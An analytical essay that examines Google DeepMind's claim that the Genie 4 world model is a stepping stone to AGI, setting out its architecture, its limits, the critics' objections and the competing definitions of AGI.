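# Is Genie 4 a stepping stone to artificial general intelligence?

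## What Genie 4 is and how it generates a world

Genie 4 is an AI model that generates a scene, with sound, as a person walks, flies or skis through it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, announced it on 27 October 2026 and called the ability to explore such environments a key stepping stone to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI differ, but it roughly means AI with human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Critics, including a columnist at the technology site TechRadar, replied that generating a convincing world does not show understanding of the real one.

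That exchange mixes two claims. The training claim is that generated worlds help to train and test agents, which are systems that choose actions to reach goals in an environment. The understanding claim is that generating a realistic world requires or shows understanding of the real one. A person can accept either claim and reject the other. How much Genie 4 supports each depends a good deal on how it works, which Google has only partly disclosed.

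A session begins with a text description or an image. Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, shows a skier's view of an alpine course, a meadow with a river of pink satin running through it, and a robot arm holding a pipette. Users steer with a keyboard and mouse and type further prompts to change what happens. The model produces each frame of these scenes, called generated worlds, during the session, and nobody builds them beforehand. As far as Google has described the system, places the camera has not yet reached do not exist until it gets there.

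### World models, video generators and game engines

Genie 4 is what researchers call a world model. *Genie 3*, the announcement of the previous version (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025), defines world models as AI systems that "use their understanding of the world to simulate aspects of it", so that an agent can predict how an environment will evolve and how its own actions will affect it. Whether such systems understand the world is disputed, so a more neutral definition is a system that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions.

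In symbols, let $x_t$ be what an observer sees at time step $t$ (for Genie, one frame of video) and let $a_t$ be the action taken at that step. A world model then estimates

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t,\ a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

which is the probability of each possible next frame, given all the frames and actions so far. It has to be a probability because the past rarely settles the future. A door that nobody has opened yet could lead to a kitchen or to a cupboard. The model picks one of the likely continuations, displays it, adds it to the history and starts again. Genie also takes a text description, $c$, so for a given series of actions the probability of a whole session of $T$ frames is a long product:

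$$p(x_2, \dots, x_T \mid x_1, a_1, \dots, a_{T-1}, c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t,\ a_1, \dots, a_t,\ c)$$

Engineers call this kind of generation auto-regressive. At 24 frames a second, one minute of play takes 1,440 frames, and the model has about 42 milliseconds to generate each one. The method's characteristic weakness is drift, the gradual loss of consistency as a session goes on. The model predicts each frame from the history of earlier ones, so a slightly wrong frame affects later predictions, and errors accumulate over many frames. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that this accumulation makes generating an environment frame by frame a harder technical problem than generating an entire video.

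A video generator such as Google's Veo has an easier task because its formula contains no actions. It estimates $p(x_1, \dots, x_T \mid c)$, the probability of a whole clip given a description, and it can generate the beginning and the end together so that they fit. A world model cannot do that because it has to finish each frame before it receives the user's next action.

A game engine, by contrast, stores a state $s_t$, a list of every object with its position, speed and condition, and updates it with rules that programmers wrote, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. A separate routine then draws the picture from the state, $x_t = g(s_t)$. If a player drops a sword in a cellar and comes back an hour later, the sword is still there because its coordinates are still in the list. Genie has no published equivalent of that list, so whether the sword is still there depends on how well the model uses the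 old frames in which it appeared. Researchers use the terms persistence and object permanence for objects and places staying the same while out of view.

*Game Worlds on Tap*, an article on Genie 2, draws the same distinction between two products of late 2024. Genie 2 predicted the next frame from earlier frames and keyboard input, doing the work of both a graphics engine and a physics engine. A system from the company World Labs turned a single image into a 3D mesh and left the physics, the rendering and the player's character to other software. Genie is less reliable than an engine but can simulate a wider range of things, because an engine handles only what somebody has coded, which rarely includes something like a river of satin.

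### The first Genie and its learned controls

Google DeepMind has published a detailed design for only the first version of Genie, which Bruce, Dennis, Edwards and colleagues describe in *Genie* (2024). They wanted to learn a controllable world from internet video, but recordings of people playing games show the screen and not the button presses. Without a record of each action $a_t$, a model trained on these recordings could generate video but would give the user no way to control it.

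"Genie: Generative Interactive Environments" describes the original Genie, a three-part system with about 11 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). It was trained on 6.8 million sixteen-second clips of 2D platform games, or roughly 30,000 hours, filtered from about 55 million clips. The video ran at ten frames a second and had a very low resolution of 160 by 90 pixels.

The video tokenizer compresses each frame by cutting it into small patches and replacing every patch with a code from a fixed vocabulary of 1,024, much as a language model uses a fixed set of word pieces. These codes form a latent representation, a compressed internal description that the model learns, so the rest of the system does not have to predict raw pixels. A matching decoder turns the codes back into pixels.

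The latent action model learns a set of controls from video without action labels. An encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame, and summarises the change between them as one of eight codes. A decoder then reconstructs the next frame from the earlier frames and that code. Eight options carry only three bits of information, far too little to describe a picture, but the decoder can infer the background and scenery from the earlier frames. The code is therefore most useful when it captures whatever matters most to the picture and can't be predicted from the past, which in a platform game is usually what the player just did. Training thus pushes the codes towards meanings such as "move left", "move right" or "jump". Bruce and colleagues found that a given code tended to keep its meaning from one scene to another, so a newcomer could learn the controls by trying them out.

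The dynamics model, which has about 10 billion of the system's parameters, predicts the codes for the next frame from the latent actions and the codes for earlier frames. In training, the researchers hid a random share of the codes and had the model fill them in. During play, the model starts with a blank frame and fills it in over 25 rounds, keeping its most confident predictions in each round.

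After training, the encoder that inferred the actions is no longer needed, because a person chooses them instead. The person supplies a starting image and presses one of eight buttons. The dynamics model then predicts the codes for the next frame, and the tokenizer's decoder turns those codes into an image. The person presses a button again to generate the following frame.

One experiment tested whether the learned codes correspond to real controls. The researchers used the latent action model to label recordings of expert play in CoinRun, a platform game the model had almost certainly never encountered, and trained an agent to predict those labels. About 200 examples with real button presses were enough to translate the codes into buttons, and the agent then scored as well as one trained on real button presses throughout.

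However, the latent action model encodes whatever is surprising in the next frame, and its training objective doesn't distinguish a player's decision from a gust of wind or the arrival of a second character. This weakness matters less in platform games with one hero and a simple camera. By later standards, the system was also slow, at about one frame a second, and had a short memory, limited to the last 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of footage at the training rate.

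### Genie 2, Genie 3 and Project Genie

Google DeepMind (2024) announced Genie 2 that December, moving from flat platform games to 3D scenes. The company described the design only in outline. An autoencoder compresses the frames, and a large transformer (the type of network behind most language models) predicts the next compressed frame from the earlier ones and the user's action. It does so by diffusion, a process that starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Genie 2 took keyboard input, but Google has not published how it matched key presses to its training videos or whether it kept some form of the eight-code trick.

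The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Genie 2*, compared Genie 2 with Oasis, a playable imitation of Minecraft from the companies Decart and Etched. In Oasis, players who looked straight up at the sky and then back down found themselves in a new world. Willison noted that Genie 2 at least partly dealt with this problem, since it could reproduce some of what had gone out of view. According to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds*, Genie 2 produced 360p video and could in theory run for up to 60 seconds, but often started to go wrong much earlier.

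Genie 3 followed in August 2025 and was the first of the series to respond in real time, at 720p and 24 frames a second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter reported that its worlds stayed largely consistent for several minutes and that its visual memory reached back about one minute. That is up to 1,440 frames, compared with 16 for the first Genie, and the model has to draw on them several times a second as new input arrives. They describe the consistency as emergent, meaning that it arose from training, without an explicit 3D map. Other methods for building navigable scenes, such as NeRFs and Gaussian splatting, depend on such a map. The Genie 3 team also replaced the human player with SIMA, Google DeepMind's agent for 3D virtual settings. SIMA received goals and sent navigation actions to Genie 3, which had no information about those goals.

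Parker-Holder and Fruchter do not give Genie 3's architecture, size or training data, or the mechanism behind its one-minute memory. The same details are missing for Genie 4. Three weeks after the launch, gen-ai.news' *Genie 4 is now available* (2026) noted that Google had not yet detailed the full scope of the technical improvements. Anyone who argues from the current model's inner workings that it does or does not understand anything is therefore extrapolating from a 2024 design that may have little in common with it.

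The public first got access to Genie 3 through Project Genie, an experimental prototype app that Google opened on 29 January 2026 to US subscribers to AI Ultra, its most expensive AI plan (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). The app combined Genie 3 with the image generator Nano Banana Pro and with Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models. According to Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Rolls Out Project Genie to AI Ultra Subscribers*, the app limited sessions to 60 seconds because of cost, since each session ties up dedicated hardware for as long as it lasts. In May Google extended the app to adult Ultra subscribers worldwide and, as Engadget's *Project Genie adds Google Street View integration* reported, let them start from real places on Google Maps, beginning with locations in the US.

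### What Genie 4 adds

Sound is the clearest new feature. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, calls Genie 4 Google's first real-time world model with native audio, meaning that the system generates sound along with the picture. Rivas and Kumar (2026), in *Genie 4 is now available*, say the audio ranges from background noise to dialogue with characters and changes as the scene unfolds. In the notation above, the observation $x_t$ now includes a short segment of sound as well as a frame, and the two have to match. For example, a footstep on leaves should crunch when the foot lands.

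Users can also type to alter the weather, add a character, move the camera or set off an event while a scene is running. Genie 3 already had this capability, which Parker-Holder and Fruchter called promptable world events, giving changes of weather and new characters as examples. But it was new to users of the app, and several press reports listed it among the new features. Genie 4's advance is more in how long and involved the events can be.

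*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026), the launch post, also advertises advanced physics and natural human motion. Google's product page describes colliding objects, flowing water, trees that sway in the wind and characters that move and behave naturally. *空气动力学、碰撞都能模拟* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, went further and put the simulation of aerodynamics and collisions in its headline. Such phrases can mean either physical plausibility, which is looking right to a human viewer, or physical accuracy, which is matching what would really happen, as measured against a real or computed outcome. Google describes chains of events as "plausible cause-and-effect sequences", which is the weaker claim, and the product page supports it with recordings but no measurements.

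### The Gemini loop

Genie 4 works with other Google DeepMind models. According to the company, Gemini Omni, which generates images and video, grounds the simulation in how the real world looks and behaves, while other Gemini models supply the reasoning that helps keep it coherent.

Google does not specify what "anchors" means in engineering terms. Genie 4 could be a version of Omni that Google trained further to respond to actions. It could also have learned by imitating Omni's output, or Omni could run alongside it during a session.

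The reasoning side is easier to reconstruct. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini splits the user's goal into steps and continuously analyses the frames as Genie 4 generates them, tracking progress and confirming that each step is complete. gen-ai.news' *Google's next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) identifies the model as Gemini 3.8 Flash and calls it the underlying engine of the simulation. "Planner and supervisor" is probably more accurate than "engine", since Google credits Omni with the look and behaviour of the world.

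A robotics demonstration gives the best view of how the plan gets from one model to the other. Gemini 4 Argon, another model in the family, writes a detailed multi-step plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it renders. If ordinary sessions work in the same way, which seems likely, then the description in the formula is no longer fixed. It becomes $c_t$, a caption that the planner rewrites as it goes:

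$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t,\ a_1, \dots, a_t,\ c_t), \qquad c_t = \text{plan}(\text{goal},\ x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

In another of Google's examples, a laboratory robot arm dispenses liquid into a plate and sets off tiny electric sparks. Under this arrangement, the planner might first send a caption about lowering the pipette. It would check the frames until the pipette was down, then send a caption about dispensing the liquid, and finally one about the sparks. Genie 4 would have to render each stage convincingly, but it would not have to determine their order.

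This complicates the understanding claim. When a long sequence comes out in the right order, a language model may have planned it, in which case the sequence is weak evidence of what the world generator has learned from video. "Genie 4" can fairly be used as the name for the whole assembly, but the argument is then about what Gemini understands. The planner also supervises the sequence using generated frames, so it can confirm that a step looks finished but can't check whether the right volume of liquid reached the plate, because there is no stored state to check against.

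The loop supports the training claim more clearly, because a simulator that can simulate a ten-step event on request is more useful for training agents than one that can only generate scenery.

### How long a session lasts

Reports of Genie 4's session length conflict, mostly because they measure different things. At the launch, gen-ai.news wrote that the maximum length had doubled from one minute to roughly two. This was not necessarily an improvement on Genie 3, which Parker-Holder and Fruchter had credited with a few minutes of continuous interaction in August 2025. The one minute was the cap in the Project Genie app, and Google has since raised it: overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026) gives three minutes per generation for Genie 3 as of November. Google's product page puts Genie 4 at "around a minute".

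| System | Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 2 | up to 60 seconds | theoretical limit, with errors often much earlier | Engadget |
| Genie 3 | a few minutes | continuous interaction the model supports | Parker-Holder and Fruchter |
| Genie 3 | about one minute | how far back its visual memory reaches | Parker-Holder and Fruchter |
| Genie 3 in Project Genie, January 2026 | 60 seconds | cap set by the app | Particle.news |
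| Genie 3 in Project Genie, November 2026 | 3 minutes | cap set by the app | overfeed.news |
| Genie 4 at launch | about two minutes | maximum length of an experience | gen-ai.news |
| Genie 4, product page | around a minute | continuous interaction the model supports | Google DeepMind |

Google's two statements about continuous interaction are directly comparable, and they give a shorter duration for Genie 4 than for its predecessor. Google doesn't explain why. It may have traded length for quality, since richer images, sound and a second model in the loop all take computing time, but this is a guess. The "doubling" therefore can't be cited as evidence that the model now keeps a world consistent for longer.

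### Stated limits and access

Coherence is the first limitation on Google's list. Visual details and object permanence can drift, and Google DeepMind says that this becomes more noticeable as a simulation runs longer, after several complex prompt edits, or when the user navigates around the scene. In a newsletter article, *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, Popular AI (2026) describes someone who turns a corner in a castle and comes back to find an extra tower where there was empty sky. Popular AI suggests that this error would be acceptable to a film-maker trying out a shot but not to the designer of a persistent game world. Agent training is closer to the game designer's case, because trainers want a simulator that allows long exploration with frequent changes.

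Genie 4 also has narrower acknowledged weaknesses. Interactions among several users or independent agents in a shared environment remain a research problem. The model cannot reproduce real locations with perfect accuracy, and legible writing often appears only if the opening description contains the text. Sessions are short, and real-time audio needs to be more accurate.

Most of these limitations were also listed for Genie 3, but the limited action space is no longer on the list. In 2025 Parker-Holder and Fruchter cautioned that agents could directly perform only a limited range of actions, and that the agent did not necessarily carry out the events a text prompt could trigger. Google does not say that the range has since widened. The controls it describes for Genie 4 are still keyboard, mouse and text, and in the robotics demonstration the plan arrives as captions, whereas a real robot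 arm needs motor commands.

At first only selected testers could use Genie 4. On 18 November 2026 Google began to offer it in Project Genie to eligible AI Ultra subscribers, with a waiting list for the cheaper AI Pro plan. A day later, Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026) announced that developers could use the model at 720p, with audio and real-time controls, through the interface that lets outside programs call Google's models. Developers can also use it in Google AI Studio, the company's workbench for them. All of its video and audio carries SynthID, an imperceptible watermark that identifies AI-generated material. As of December 2026, outside researchers can test the system themselves instead of judging it from Google's recordings, for example by sending it the same sequence of actions a hundred times and comparing the results.

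## What Google DeepMind claimed and what its critics objected

When Google DeepMind launched Genie 4, it called the ability to explore "an unlimited range of realistic environments" a "key stepping stone on the path to AGI". It added that more lifelike settings for training and testing agents bring "their successful deployment in the physical world" closer. Eric Hal Schwartz quoted both statements in his TechRadar opinion column *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'* on 31 October 2026, but was not persuaded.

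Both statements concern agents and the places where they practise, not understanding, so both belong to the training claim. Google doesn't specify whose ability to explore matters. If it means an agent's ability, the statement is nearly true by definition, because a system that could cope with any realistic environment would already have much of what people mean by general intelligence. Google may instead mean that generated worlds now give agents somewhere to explore, which is a claim about a tool and could be false. The sentence about training and testing suggests this second reading.

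### How the wording changed after Genie 3

The phrase "key stepping stone on the path to AGI" dates from at least August 2025, when Parker-Holder and Fruchter applied it to world models in general. Their reason was that such models "make it possible to train AI agents in an unlimited curriculum" of rich simulated environments. A curriculum here is a series of training tasks, usually ordered from easy to hard. They also expected to use generated worlds to evaluate agents, find their weaknesses, and teach them to handle the unexpected through "what if" scenarios.

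By October 2026 Google DeepMind had replaced "rich" with "realistic" and "truer-to-life", and had extended its argument to the physical world. This claim is harder to satisfy. Variety alone might have been enough for the 2025 version, since an agent that practises in thousands of strange worlds could learn to adapt even if none of them obeys real physics. An agent meant to work in a real laboratory or warehouse needs practice worlds that accurately simulate the things it will handle there.

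When Google opened Genie 3 to subscribers in January 2026, Rivas and colleagues wrote in the company's post that building AGI "requires systems that navigate the diversity of the real world", and that Google developed Genie 3 to meet this challenge. They also conceded that the generated worlds might not always follow real-world physics.

Some coverage made the claim stronger. In the headline of *Google mener dette verktøyet er et stort skritt mot kunstig, generell intelligens*, a report on the Norwegian technology site Digi, Knudsen (2026) describes a "large step" towards AGI rather than a stepping stone. Knudsen also writes that Google has previously described world models as *the* key to AGI, a much stronger claim than "a key stepping stone".

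### Where Google does claim understanding

Schwartz's headline denies that AI understands the real world. Google has claimed that it does, though not in the two launch statements. Parker-Holder and Fruchter defined world models as systems that use their understanding of the world, and credited Google's video generators Veo 2 and Veo 3 with "a deep understanding of intuitive physics". In the abstract of a keynote for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, they attributed "a rich understanding of the world" to Genie 3, offered its water, lighting and ecosystems as the evidence, and turned to AGI in the next sentence.

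Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, has made the connection to AGI most directly. In an interview about Genie 3, he said that a truly general AI "clearly needs to understand the physical world", according to TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* (2025). Google introduced the interview as a discussion of how "world model capabilities are helping AI understand reality".

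The company has given two reasons for thinking that Genie matters to AGI. Agents can train in the worlds it generates, and the model itself may have some of the understanding that a general intelligence needs. Only the first reason appears in the October statements, but a journalist who has followed Google's announcements could reasonably have both in mind.

### The critics and the defenders

Schwartz objects in the headline that "creating convincing fake worlds doesn't mean AI understands the real one", and adds beneath it that impressive simulations are a long way from human-level intelligence. Schwartz opens the column by complaining that Google "seems incapable of announcing an impressive AI achievement without dragging" AGI into the conversation, but concedes that Genie 4 is an extraordinary piece of technology and that the doubt persists "despite the science behind that claim", perhaps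 out of cynicism.

Popular AI is harder to place on either side. It argues that a watermelon bursting believably in one clip doesn't establish that mass, force and momentum stay consistent over hundreds of variations, and that a fluent-looking robot demonstration doesn't prove a real machine would learn to move dependably from it. But it also argues that visible errors in Genie 4's worlds don't show that the model lacks an internal representation of space, because nobody outside Google knows enough about its internals to say.

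Starling Lab (2026), a Stanford University centre, tried Genie 3 on a historical photograph of the Dust Bowl and raised a different worry, as it considered the realism itself to be the problem. For about thirty seconds the scene was coherent enough for a casual viewer to mistake it for a real place, and then textures and shapes degraded. Viewers could not tell from the picture which parts came from the photograph and which the model had invented. The trial used the older model and concerned historical evidence, not AGI, but it is a concrete example of a generated world that looks convincing but doesn't reliably inform people.

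The most detailed criticism of the training claim comes from Zheng Jiamei, a writer for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, in *拉爆游戏引擎？* (2026). Zheng objects that Gemini both writes the captions for Genie 4 and judges the resulting frames. In a real laboratory, whether a robot arm fills the right well of a plate depends on where the arm is, but in a generated one the caption may also influence the outcome. If the caption describes liquid going into the well, Genie 4 may show that happening however badly the arm was aimed. Gemini then records a success, which Zheng compares to the Chinese saying about a courtier who pointed at a deer and called it a horse.

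A little notation shows why this would matter for training. Let $\pi_\theta(a)$ be the probability that an agent with adjustable parameters $\theta$ chooses action $a$, and let $q(a, c)$ be the probability that the generated frames show success after that action under caption $c$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the agent's expected success rate:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, q(a, c)$$

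If the caption determines the outcome, $q(a, c)$ has the same value $q$ for every action. The probabilities $\pi_\theta(a)$ add up to one, so $J(\theta) = q$ whatever the agent does. The agent therefore cannot improve its score, and it learns nothing about aiming. Zheng proposes testing for this fault by running the same starting scene twice, with the pipette aimed at the well in one run and clearly to the side in the other, and checking whether the results differ. For a board game, a separate program could check that each move is legal, but Zheng warns that this program is of limited use if it gets its information from the same faulty frames.

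Zheng argues that this could happen but does not present measurements showing that it does. Keeping the goal from the world model, as Google did when it tested SIMA in Genie 3, is a partial remedy. A weaker bias may still remain, because people are more likely to film and post successful attempts than failed ones, and a model trained on such videos could be biased toward predicting success. The objection is therefore serious for the planned demonstrations Google showed at the launch, but less serious for the training claim in general.

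Defenders usually begin with the drawbacks of training in the real world. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, Parker-Holder says that letting agents learn there would be "dangerous and costly", which makes simulation attractive. ifanr's *刚刚，谷歌 Genie 4 发布，120 秒的世界却让我看见 AI 的未来* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, makes the same case for robots, which need equipment, space and many repeated trials, some of them hazardous. It says robots could practise in generated worlds if the model simulates the physical environment accurately. Within a few lines, the article moves between this conditional claim and a heading announcing that AI is beginning to understand how the world works, though the text below that heading is about Gemini's planning.

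### The two arguments, premise by premise

Written out in full, the training claim needs four premises:

1. Progress towards AGI depends on agents that can reach goals in a wide range of environments.
2. Such agents need more varied and realistic practice than the physical world and hand-built simulators can supply safely and at a reasonable cost.
3. Genie 4 can supply that practice, with worlds whose outcomes depend on what the agent does.
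4. Skills learned in those worlds carry over to other environments, above all the physical world.
5. Therefore, Genie 4 brings AGI closer.

The understanding claim takes another route:

6. Genie 4 generates convincing worlds.
7. To generate a convincing world, a system must predict how real things behave.
8. A system that predicts how real things behave understands them, at least in part.
9. AGI requires an understanding of the physical world.
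10. Therefore, Genie 4 has part of what AGI requires.

| Objection | Raised by | Premise in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A convincing fake world doesn't show understanding of the real one | Schwartz | 7 or 8 |
| One believable clip doesn't show consistent physics | Popular AI | 7 |
| Viewers can't tell what the model has invented | Starling Lab | 7 |
| The caption, not the action, may decide the outcome | Zheng | 3 |
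| A good robot demonstration doesn't show that a real robot would benefit | Popular AI | 4 |

Schwartz's headline doesn't contradict premises 1 to 4, so Google could accept it without giving up either of its launch statements. Pilots learn from flight simulators even though the simulators don't understand flying. And even if Google showed that agents trained in Genie worlds make better robots, a sceptic could still deny that Genie understands anything. To this extent, the two sides are addressing different questions.

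The headline and the training claim are connected through physical accuracy. A flight simulator is useful because engineers put the right aerodynamics into it, and one with the wrong aerodynamics would teach pilots to fly in ways that crash real planes. Any training for the physical world likewise requires physical accuracy, at least in whatever matters for the task. If "understands the real world" means only "predicts it accurately", then a model that fails to understand the world also fails as a training ground for robots, and the headline is also an objection to premise 4. If "understands" means something richer, such as grasping why things happen, the training claim doesn't depend on it.

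The remark that impressive simulations are far from human-level intelligence contradicts none of the ten statements, because a system can be a stepping stone to that intelligence and still be far from it.

### What "stepping stone" could mean

Much of the disagreement depends on this metaphor, which has at least four readings. They make very different predictions.

If Genie is a necessary stepping stone, nobody will reach AGI without generated worlds. A single AGI developed without them would refute this claim, but no success with Genie could prove it, because another route might always exist. Viviane Clay, a researcher at the University of Osnabrück who works on AI agents with simulated or physical bodies, made an argument that seems to favour this reading. She told Quanta Magazine (2022) that there was no proof of any intelligence "that is not learning through interacting with the world".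 Even if this is still true, it makes interaction necessary without showing that the worlds must be generated. The January statement by Rivas and colleagues has the same gap, because even if AGI must navigate a diverse world, it doesn't follow that it must have trained in Genie.

There are other sources of worlds. *Using Unity to Help Solve Intelligence* (Carter, Sanchez and colleagues, 2020) described how DeepMind built environments for its agents in Unity, a commercial game engine. A year later DeepMind presented XLand, which used programmed rules to produce a vast number of 3D games with ramps, obstacles and movable objects.

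On the *useful* reading, generated worlds make AGI come sooner or cost less than it otherwise would. This is the most natural reading of Google's words, since its stated reason in 2025 was that world models make a kind of training possible. It is also the reading that researchers can test most directly. They could train two copies of an agent on the same budget, one in Genie worlds and the other in hand-built simulators or on real recordings, and then compare them on tasks that neither had practised, including some with a real robot. If the Genie-trained copy repeatedly did no better, that would count against the claim for this generation of the model, but it would not settle the matter for later ones.

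A supply of good worlds could still fail to produce general intelligence. *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, distinguishes between how much better an AGI would do in a training environment than other systems and how easily training there would produce an AGI. Training usually works by small adjustments that each slightly reduce the system's errors, so it can produce a narrow strategy even where general ability would eventually score higher. The post contrasts "easy paths", where many environments would push a system towards AGI, with "hard paths", where few would. On hard paths, an unlimited range of worlds helps only if it includes the rare ones that work, and Google hasn't explained how it would recognise them.

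Training in varied worlds may encourage an agent to learn general skills, because a trick that works on one ski slope will probably fail in a laboratory or a railway station. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) extends this idea, arguing that all learning systems have to explore, including those that learn from fixed datasets, and that continually finding and solving new problems is "a promising path to more general intelligence". That claim is about the process of finding problems, though. A world generator provides places to look for them, but someone or something still has to choose which worlds are worth generating.

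On the "sufficient with more scale" reading, a larger Genie, trained on more video, would eventually be an AGI or produce one. This reading would be doubtful if the worlds or the agents trained in them stopped improving as Google added data and computing power. Google doesn't appear to believe it. According to ifanr, Tejas Kulkarni, a research lead at Google DeepMind, told followers of the launch that an important direction is the hybrid world model, which combines the structured reasoning of language models with the sensory simulation of world models. Google's use of Gemini to plan events in Genie 4 reflects the same view.

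On one reading, calling Genie 4 a stepping stone means only that it came out before AGI. That is false only if AGI was already here or will never come. This reading is too weak to be interesting, since everything else that companies released in October 2026 would qualify too, but it is easy to slip into when looking back. For example, TechTalks' *Is DeepMind’s new reinforcement learning system a step toward general AI?* (2021) asked almost exactly the same question about XLand that people now ask about Genie 4. DeepMind's goal then was an agent "whose behaviour generalises beyond the set of games it was trained on". XLand plainly came before Genie in the same line of research, but that doesn't show whether it brought AGI any closer.

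### How the verdict changes with the definition of AGI

Google DeepMind researchers published a definition of AGI in *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues, 2023). The paper grades systems by performance and generality, with five levels above level 0, which is no AI. An "emerging" AGI equals or slightly surpasses an unskilled person on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on those tasks, and the higher levels are "expert", "virtuoso" and "superhuman". The paper placed ChatGPT and similar chatbots of the time at the "emerging" level.

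Under this scheme, physical ability adds to a system's generality but isn't required for AGI. Deploying agents in the physical world, which Google discussed in its Genie 4 launch statement, is therefore valuable but optional by its own researchers' standard. The scheme also judges systems by what they can do, not how they do it, and explicitly does not require AGI to think or understand in a human-like way. Anyone who adopts it can grant Schwartz's headline and drop premise 9, at least where "understanding" means more than performance. In its launch statements, Google does not address the remaining question, which is whether practice in generated worlds improves an agent's reasoning, planning and learning on tasks that don't require a body.

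Hassabis uses a stricter definition. In interviews he has defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of a human being, because the human mind is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible. Those capabilities include judging whether a stack of plates will fall and imagining a room from another angle. A chatbot that outperforms lawyers but can't do these things would not qualify. This definition makes world models much more important, whether as training grounds or as components, and premise 9 follows almost directly from it. It also strengthens the objection, because a system that only appears to grasp the physical world would not count as AGI.

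An older definition suits the training claim best. Carter and colleagues wrote in 2020 that, in pursuit of AGI, DeepMind sought "agents that can achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The phrase closely follows a definition of intelligence that Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2007. They expressed it as a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

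Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward of agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count for more. The score $\Upsilon$ adds up the agent's performance over all environments that a computer could produce. Nobody can calculate it exactly, but it expresses the idea that intelligence is the ability to do well in many different environments. On this view, premise 1 is true by definition, and a machine that produces new environments on request helps both to train a general agent and to measure it. The remaining doubts concern premises 3 and 4.

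Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, both said in 2026 that AGI is, in effect, already here. If they are right about systems that existed before 27 October, Genie 4 came too late to be a step towards AGI. The claim that training in generated worlds is necessary for AGI would also be false, unless those systems had trained that way. Google would lose little except the AGI label, because it could still argue that Genie is a step towards capable robots, the subject of its second launch statement.

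Google's case is therefore strongest if AGI means reaching goals in many environments, and weakest if AGI has already arrived. Under the definition in *Levels of AGI*, the case depends on Genie helping with non-physical tasks, a benefit missing from the launch statements. Genie could play its largest role under Hassabis's definition, but that claim would also need the most proof.

### Whether the label is marketing

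Schwartz's complaint about Google's habits is separate from the argument about understanding. It says nothing against any premise, and a company can have a commercial motive for saying something true. Still, the complaint has a respectable form. Let $T$ stand for "this product brings AGI closer" and $S$ for "Google says that it does". Bayes' rule gives the odds on $T$ after the announcement:

$$\frac{P(T \mid S)}{P(\neg T \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid T)}{P(S \mid \neg T)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(\neg T)}$$

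One version of the complaint is that the label is uninformative, rather than false. If Google would describe an impressive product as a step towards AGI whether or not it was one, the first fraction on the right equals one, and the announcement should not change a reader's opinion.

Some facts fit the charge. Google sells access to Genie through its subscription plans, and in January it mentioned its "AGI mission" in a post inviting subscribers to create and explore worlds. According to ifanr, the testers it chose for Genie 4 work in film, games, journalism, education and engineering, and a film director trying out camera angles doesn't need AGI. Google has also used the same phrase for two generations of the model without indicating how far along the path to AGI either of them is.

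The best reply is that DeepMind was already linking AGI to an ever-growing supply of environments in 2020, more than three years before the first Genie. Carter and colleagues wrote that year that DeepMind must "continually create new environments" to probe abilities it had not yet tested. They were discussing research tools that subscribers could not buy. XLand continued the programme, and Google tried out Genie 3 with SIMA at Genie 3's launch. AGI also did not dominate the latest announcement. Hadsell and colleagues' one-sentence summary of their launch post lists audio, physics, human motion and steering by Gemini, but omits AGI.

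This history makes it likely that Google means what it says, and Schwartz exaggerates in calling it "incapable" of leaving AGI out. But sincerity doesn't increase the first fraction in Bayes' rule. A laboratory that has believed for years that varied environments lead to AGI will probably describe each better world generator as a step towards it, even one that turns out to make no difference. Readers would learn more if Google said beforehand what result would count as a step, such as how much more often a robot succeeds after practising in Genie 4. *Levels of AGI* provides a scale for this, but neither launch statement places Genie 4, or any agent trained in it, on that scale.

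## Whether general intelligence needs a model of the world

Genie would matter a great deal to AGI if general intelligence required a model of the world. Long before Genie, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that people and animals carry in their heads a "small-scale model" of reality and of their own possible actions. With such a model, someone standing at a stream can imagine the jump, decide the far bank is too far away and look for a bridge instead. Craik added that the model need not look like the thing it represents. His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that worked like the tides in the ways that mattered.

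Craik offered this as a hypothesis about how minds work. Several researchers have tried to settle by proof whether an intelligent system must contain such a model.

### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is the best-known attempt to show that a model is necessary. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does for a room. Conant and Ashby claimed that any regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must make a model of the system. Engineers had previously regarded this as one option among many.

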